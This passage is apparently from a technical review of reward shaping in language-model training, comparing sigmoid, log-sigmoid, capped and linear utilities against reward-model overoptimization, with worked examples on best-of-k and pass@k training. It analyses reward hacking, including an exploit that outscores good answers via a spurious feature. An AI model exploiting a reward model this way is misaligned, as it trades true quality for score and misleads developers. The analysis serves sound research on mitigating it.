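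More concave utilities did not consistently do better. A linear reward came a close second on both tests. The log-sigmoid, the only utility in the table that is strictly concave everywhere, came third, beating the starting model on MT-Bench but falling slightly below it on the adjusted win rate. Another linear method, which averaged the weights of five reward models and trained on the resulting raw score, also did well, with a win rate of 60.7%.

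An upper limit on the reward is not enough either. Clipping sets a limit, but it rises with the running mean, so a policy that learns to get higher scores can keep gaining. This probably explains why clipping did no better than the raw score. In a separate experiment, a fixed cap of 5 did reduce overoptimization, but so did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with no cap.

### Shape, scale or a steadier critic

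All the runs in the table used a KL coefficient of 0.005, so they differed in the effective strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model's scores for a prompt average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The sigmoid's reference is then about 0, and the log-sigmoid's is 1.04, the 85th percentile. The local KL coefficients are:

| Score | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
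| 3 | 0.005 | 0.041 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.72 | 2.03 |

The sigmoid had the heaviest penalty of the three at each of these scores and the best result, while the raw score had the lightest penalty and the worst result. Min-max rescaling fits this pattern. If scores range over 20 points, dividing them by 20 has the same effect on the best policy as raising the KL coefficient from 0.005 to 0.1. Dividing by a standard deviation of 2 is equivalent to raising it only to 0.01, which may be why that version failed. Wang and colleagues had more success with the log-sigmoid in their experiments with a single reward model, where they used coefficients of at least 0.02, although scores from different reward models are not strictly comparable.

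Smaller rewards could also help the critic. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's errors were smaller and steadier with the sigmoid, and they suggest that large rewards make the critic's task harder. They prove an upper bound on the variance of the critic's training target, but with their settings the bound is 1,000,000, too high to explain the result. The idea is still plausible, because a final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. But this benefit would not depend on the sigmoid's curvature, since min-max rescaling, which is linear, keeps rewards in the same range.

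A second set of experiments supports the critic explanation. Fu and colleagues trained four models on about 43,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness prompts and used GPT-5-nano as the judge. (Two authors checked 200 comparisons by hand and got win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.) When they trained Gemma2-9B on the raw score with PPO, the proxy score rose at first while the win rate fell, as in ordinary overoptimization. Then the proxy score collapsed too, and the win rate dropped to zero. A policy that exploits its reward model should still get high scores, so the collapse suggests that the training method failed. Training on the sigmoid instead avoided the collapse.

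GRPO has no critic, and its standardization removes differences of scale, so it gives a cleaner test of curvature. The sigmoid's advantage was much smaller under GRPO. The raw score and the sigmoid behaved similarly on Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B, and the raw score finished slightly ahead on Qwen3-4B, with a win rate of about 84% against the sigmoid's 81%. The best evidence for curvature in these experiments comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the only one of the four models to show a clear benefit. Its win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the raw score while the proxy score kept rising, but ended near 62% with the sigmoid. With 256 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the final gap of 10 points is probably more than sampling error, although another pair of training runs might differ.

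Two results with PPO also suggest that the shape of the reward curve matters. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, so that it was nearly flat at the starting scores and steepest at high ones. It had the same upper limit as the ordinary sigmoid, but the model learned slowly at first and then overoptimized. They also extended training to a second pass over the data, and the win rate fell with min-max rescaling but stayed high with the sigmoid. This second result is weaker evidence, because a linear reward with a heavier KL penalty might have kept the win rate high for as long.

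Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less. A developer who can measure true quality throughout training could train on the raw score, stop near the peak, and lose little quality.

### A linear reward at the same divergence

To isolate the effect of curvature, a developer could train on each utility with several values of beta, repeat each run several times, and compare true quality at equal measured KL divergence. The linear reward should also be as easy for the critic to predict as the curved one, which the developer can arrange by dividing the raw score and beta by the same constant. For example, dividing both by 20 lowers beta from 0.1 to 0.005 and leaves the best policy unchanged, but the critic has to predict numbers only a twentieth as large.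 If the sigmoid still did better, neither the strength of the penalty nor the scale of the rewards could explain its advantage.

Wang and colleagues came close to this for the log-sigmoid by comparing it with the raw score at matched divergence. But they trained with PPO and did not rescale the raw score for the critic, so some of the log-sigmoid's advantage may still come from steadier training.

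A second control would show where any remaining advantage comes from. The log-sigmoid shifts effort between prompts and also narrows the gaps between good responses to the same prompt. A developer could give the linear reward a separate beta for each prompt, chosen to match the log-sigmoid's divergence there. If the two then performed equally well, the advantage would come from putting less effort into prompts that already have good answers, and there would be no need to make an extra point count for less among responses to the same prompt.

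In the earlier worked examples, the linear utility did better than a cap at equal divergence when all errors were ordinary, but worse when 5% of them were gross.

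## When a straight or upward-bending utility is better

In the gross-error example, a cap did better than a straight line because nearly all the highest scores came from errors. If 5% of responses were exceptionally good instead, the scores would have the same distribution, but the highest ones would belong to the best answers, and flattening would discard useful information. Flattening can also do harm when only the best of several outputs matters, when it leaves too little signal for training, or when the score already measures value correctly.

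### Exceptional answers instead of gross errors

Let the error X be standard normal for every response. Let quality V be standard normal for 95% of responses and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 for the other 5%. Attempts at an original proof might vary in quality this way, with most of them similar and a few far better or far worse.

For an ordinary response, quality makes up half of the score on average. For an exceptional one, quality accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance, so expected quality is 0.99u. The table compares the resulting curve with the one from the gross-error example.

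| Score u | Chance that the response is exceptional | Expected quality g(u) | g(u) with gross errors instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 27% | 2.53 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 77% | 4.39 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 98% | 5.88 | 0.12 |

Raising the score from 4 to 5 adds 1.86 points of quality, more than the one-point rise in score, because a score of 5 is much less likely than a 4 to come from an ordinary response with a lucky error. Beyond 5, the gain per point falls back towards 0.99, so the curve bends upward first and then becomes nearly straight.

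Choosing the wrong shape here greatly lowers average quality. At a divergence of 1 nat, training on the raw score raises average quality to 6.3, while a cap at 0.5 with beta near zero raises it to only 1.2. With gross errors, the cap did better, reaching 0.69 compared with 0.21 for the raw score.

The two cases look the same in a plot of the scores, but an expert can distinguish them by labeling a few high-scoring responses. About 1.4% of responses score above 6, so 700 draws should yield about ten of them. The expert would find either that most of these are superb or that most are ordinary.

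In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on rising thresholds also holds if quality and error swap roles. If quality has a heavy tail and error a sufficiently lighter one, then as the threshold rises, the average error above it returns to the overall average, and nearly all of any further increase in score comes from quality.

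A defender of concavity can reply that this again assumes independence. In the earlier example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, strong selection drives quality to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. There is also little evidence that ordinary prompts have exceptional answers of this kind. In the four distributions of gold scores that Aouad and colleagues plotted, the longer tail was on the low side.

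### Profits and losses

Kwa and colleagues give stock trading as an example of a heavy-tailed true reward. Financial returns include rare, enormous gains and losses, and an agent whose rewards have been bounded has no incentive to take these extremes into account.

Consider three strategies. The clipped reward limits each day's result to between -$1,000 and $1,000, while the capped reward has only the upper limit.

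| Daily results | Average profit | Average clipped reward | Average capped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 every day | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| $1,000 on 99% of days, -$200,000 on 1% | -$1,010 | $980 | -$1,010 |
| -$1,000 on 99% of days, $200,000 on 1% | $1,010 | -$980 | -$980 |

Clipping at both ends isn't concave, and it makes the ruinous second strategy look best. The cap is concave and puts the second strategy last, but it also makes the third strategy look bad, even though the third has the highest average profit.

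Whether that is a mistake depends on how often the trader can repeat the bet. Over 2,500 trading days, the third strategy loses money overall only about 0.3% of the time. A trader who would go bankrupt after a few bad weeks has good reason to avoid it, but that justifies a concave utility over total wealth, not a cap on each day's profit. With such a cap, even a bank that could easily absorb the losses would reject the strategy.

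### When only the best output counts

Suppose a developer draws k responses from the trained model and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. An extra point on a response then matters only if that response wins. If F(u) is the share of the model's responses that score at most u, a response with score u wins with probability F(u)^(k-1), so the ideal utility has slope

k × F(u)^(k-1).

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* derives this for KL-penalized training. With k equal to 4, the slope rises from 0.5 at the median to 2.9 at the 90th percentile and 3.9 at the 99th. The slope never decreases, so the utility bends upward. F describes the trained model instead of the base policy, so the developer has to solve for the policy and the utility together.

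*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies the closely related goal of making the best of n responses from the trained model beat the best of n from the base policy. The method replaces each score with its rank among the base policy's responses to the same prompt, then transforms the rank. For best-of-4, exp(10 × rank) did almost as well as a numerically optimized function. The rank itself and its logarithm did worse, although they are optimal or nearly so when the user sees a single response.

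They also consider worst-of-n, which represents an attacker who repeats a harmful request until one answer is bad enough. The best simple choice for worst-of-4 was -exp(-10 × rank), which is concave in the rank. For this kind of goal, the slope is largest at the lowest ranks, because a response matters only if it is the worst of the n.

Balashankar and colleagues tested these functions on PaLM 2 models. Best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization, and worst-of-n win rates were up to 5% higher on harmlessness. A larger reward model trained on the same datasets judged the responses, so it may share some errors with the reward model used in training.

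The result is also weaker evidence against concavity because it uses ranks. A rank cannot exceed 1, so a function that bends upward in the rank can still flatten in the score. If base scores are standard normal, exp(10 × rank) rises by about 4,400 as the score goes from 0 to 1 and by 13,000 from 1 to 2, but by only 4,200 from 2 to 3 and 300 from 3 to 4.

### Training for the best of k

Training a model to raise its average score can make its best output worse. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. On competition problems, the chance that a single program was correct rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 was correct fell from 54.1% to 51.6%, probably because the programs had become less varied.

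A developer can instead train for the expected maximum of k scores. The obvious method gives every response in a group credit for the group's best score. Poor responses then gain probability just by appearing alongside a good one, a problem *RSPO* (2025) calls "hitchhiking".

Walder and Karkhanis reduce this problem in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) by averaging over many possible groups. If k is 2 and four drafts score 0, 1, 2 and 3, there are six possible pairs. Each draft's credit is the sum of the best scores in the three pairs that contain it, divided by six. The credits are 1, 1, 1.17 and 1.5, so the three equal steps in score become steps of 0, 0.17 and 0.33, an upward bend that comes directly from the goal.

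The worst draft still has a credit of 1 in this example, and training has to subtract a baseline to remove it. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose credits average to zero, to make training more stable. The max@k goal is also harder to learn. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the number of samples needed, relative to a standard bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, grows in proportion to k.

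When answers are simply right or wrong, training a model to succeed at least once in k attempts multiplies the reward on each prompt by k × (1 - p)^(k-1), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. With k equal to 4, the multiplier is 2.9 at a success rate of 10% and 0.004 at 90%. This goal therefore implies diminishing returns in the success rate on each prompt, even though it favours an upward-bending utility among the responses to one prompt.

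*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* tested this on two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, using problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. Compared with ordinary training, training with k above 1 usually improved single-attempt results less but did better when the model had many attempts.

### Searching for discoveries

A search for a new result is an extreme case, because one success is enough and failures waste only computing time. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) argues that in such searches, training on expected reward keeps raising the average, but the best result stops improving early.

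In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a single problem while it searches for a solution. They maximize the logarithm of the average of exp(a × R), where R is the reward and a controls how much weight the best attempts get. For example, a policy that always scores 2 has the same average score as one that scores 0 half the time and 4 the other half, but with a equal to 1, the average of exp(R) is 7.4 for the first and 27.8 for the second.

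No single value of a worked well across tasks, so they adjust it for each starting solution by limiting the KL divergence it would produce. Their method improved on the best known results for almost all the problems they tried. For example, its code for one GPU task ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. But the method also reuses promising earlier solutions, so these results don't show how much the exponential contributed.

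The rewards in these problems came from running code or checking a construction. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that scientific searches often have only a proxy that is easy to compute but imperfect, so simply maximizing it can go wrong. Researchers therefore look for several different high-scoring candidates, so that a single error in the proxy is less likely to spoil all of them.

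A defender of concavity can make the same point about best-of-n whenever a learned reward model picks the winner. The winner's expected quality is g at the winning score, so the slope of the ideal utility becomes

g'(u) × k × F(u)^(k-1).

The table applies this to the earlier right-or-wrong example, where g(u) = tanh(u). Here k = 4 and F comes from the base policy, as it does at the start of training.

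| Score | Slope of g | Factor from best-of-4 | Slope of the ideal utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.61 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 3.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 3.86 | 0.04 |

Best-of-4 moves the steepest part of the curve to a higher score, but the curve still flattens above it. The factor from best-of-n is at most k, so it cannot make up for a g that has stopped rising. The curve can bend upward at the very top only if the reward model is still informative there.

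### Too little signal to learn from

Flattening can also make training slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the rewards that a language model's own responses receive. When this variance is small, the gradient, which determines each training update, is small too. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

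(average reward variance at the start)^(-1/3).

The result applies even to a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly. A proof for a simplified setting, where each response has its own adjustable parameter, also shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to improve true quality than an almost completely inaccurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward.

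If three equally likely responses score 4, 6 and 8 relative to the reference, their raw scores have a variance of 2.7, but flattening them with the log-sigmoid reduces it to 0.00006. If every prompt looked like this, the minimum training time given by the bound would grow by a factor of about 35, other things being equal.

A defender of concavity can reply that slow learning is what the developer wanted if these answers are already good enough. The bound also depends on the average variance over all training prompts, so it need not be large if some prompts still have poor answers. The objection is stronger when the developer has set the reference too low and the answers still need work.

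Multiplying the utility and beta by the same constant increases the variance without changing the best policy. But restoring the original variance on this prompt would take a factor of about 200, which would also multiply the rewards on harder prompts by 200.

Normalizing rewards within each group, as GRPO does, restores the overall spread on each prompt, but the best responses stay close together, as shown earlier. Normalization cannot help when all the rewards in a group are equal. If 95% of responses reach a cap, all eight responses in a group will reach it 66% of the time, leaving no reward differences for the model to learn from.

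Bagirov and colleagues also trained their coding model under GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. This lowered the chance that a single program was correct from 21.1% to 9.2%, whereas the graded reward had raised it. Normalization was not enough to prevent this drop. A lack of signal alone should have left the model near 21.1%, so something else probably went wrong too. A pass mark also removes the differences among failures, which a concave utility would keep.

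### An exploit that scores only slightly higher

Flattening works best against errors that produce noticeably high scores. Gans gives an example where the exploit barely outscores an honest answer. The reward is 0.6 times a response's acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that the reward model has learned to favour.

| Response | Base policy | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
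|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the base policy, average acceptability is 0.743 and its correlation with the reward is 0.88, so the reward model would look reliable in an ordinary test. As beta approaches zero, training shifts all the probability to the exploit, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

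Moderate training still helps. At a beta of 0.035, the good answer has a probability of 92% and the exploit 7%, and average acceptability reaches 0.86, close to the highest value that the raw reward allows. At a beta of 0.005, the exploit's probability rises to 69% and average acceptability falls to 0.55.

No increasing utility can rank the exploit below the good answer, whichever way it bends, but a cap can make them tie. If the cap is above 0.48 but no higher than 0.62, and beta is near zero, training removes the mediocre answer and keeps the other two in their base proportions. Average acceptability is 0.88, slightly higher than the raw reward can achieve. A cap at 0.63 leaves the exploit 0.01 ahead of the good answer, which is enough to push the exploit's share of outputs toward 100% as beta approaches zero.

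The cap would be a mistake if excellent answers scored just above the exploit. Suppose 2% of base responses are excellent instead of mediocre, with an acceptability of 0.98 and a spurious feature of 0.2, which gives them a reward of 0.668. As beta approaches zero, training on the raw reward now puts all the probability on them, and average acceptability approaches 0.98. Capping the reward at 0.62 still leaves average acceptability at 0.88.

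Flattening therefore helps here only if the developer has little to gain from the differences it erases. Gans recommends a stronger KL penalty when the reward may be wrong, which limits the exploit even if the developer doesn't know what score the exploit gets. A reward model that is more accurate among the best responses would address the cause.

### Scores that already measure value

If the score already equals a response's value, or its expected value given what the reward model can observe, then g(u) = u and the straight line is the right utility. Bending it introduces an error. We can calculate the loss exactly by substituting the formula for the optimal policy π* into the training objective. Any other policy π falls short of the best possible result by

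beta × KL(π, π*).

In the first worked example, three responses scored 0, 2 and 4, and beta was 1. If those scores were exact values, training on them would give an average value, after subtracting the penalty, of 0.747. Capping the scores at 2 would reduce this to 0.584, because the cap makes the best response too rare.

A defender of concavity can reply that exact measurement doesn't make value proportional to the score. A program's running time is easy to measure, but users may not notice any improvement below a tenth of a second. Utility can also bend upward. A program that passes nine tests out of ten may be no more useful than one that passes five, in which case the last test is worth more than the others. In both cases, the developer should convert the measurement into units of value once and not transform it again.

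The utility can also stay straight if the score is a calibrated probability of acceptance and every failure is equally bad. But a developer who finds that high scores have become overconfident during training has a good reason to make gains at the high end count for less.

A developer can also lose value by building preferences into the scorer's training, which Gans advises against. Suppose the penalty is 3 for wrongly accepting a response and 1 for wrongly rejecting one, so a developer should accept only responses with at least a 75% chance of being acceptable. A scorer that gives half of the responses 20% and the other half 80% leads to an average penalty of 0.4. If a training loss weighted by these penalties changes the scores to 30% and 70%, the developer rejects everything, and the average penalty rises to 0.5. A lower threshold would fix this example, but no threshold could separate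 the two groups if they ended up with the same score. Gans makes an exception for users who find probabilities too difficult or time-consuming to interpret.

The table lists the shape that each condition supports, for responses to the same prompt.

| Condition | Shape of utility |
|---|---|
| Quality has a heavier tail than error, and the two are independent | Bends upward, then nearly straight |
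| Large gains and losses are real and the bet is repeated many times | Straight |
| The user sees the best of k responses, and high scores are reliable | Bends upward |
| The worst of k responses matters most | Concave |
| Most responses are above the bend but still need improvement | Straight, or a bend at a higher score |
| An exploit scores slightly above good answers | A cap at or below the good answers' score, if little of value lies above it |
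| The score already equals value or expected value | Straight |
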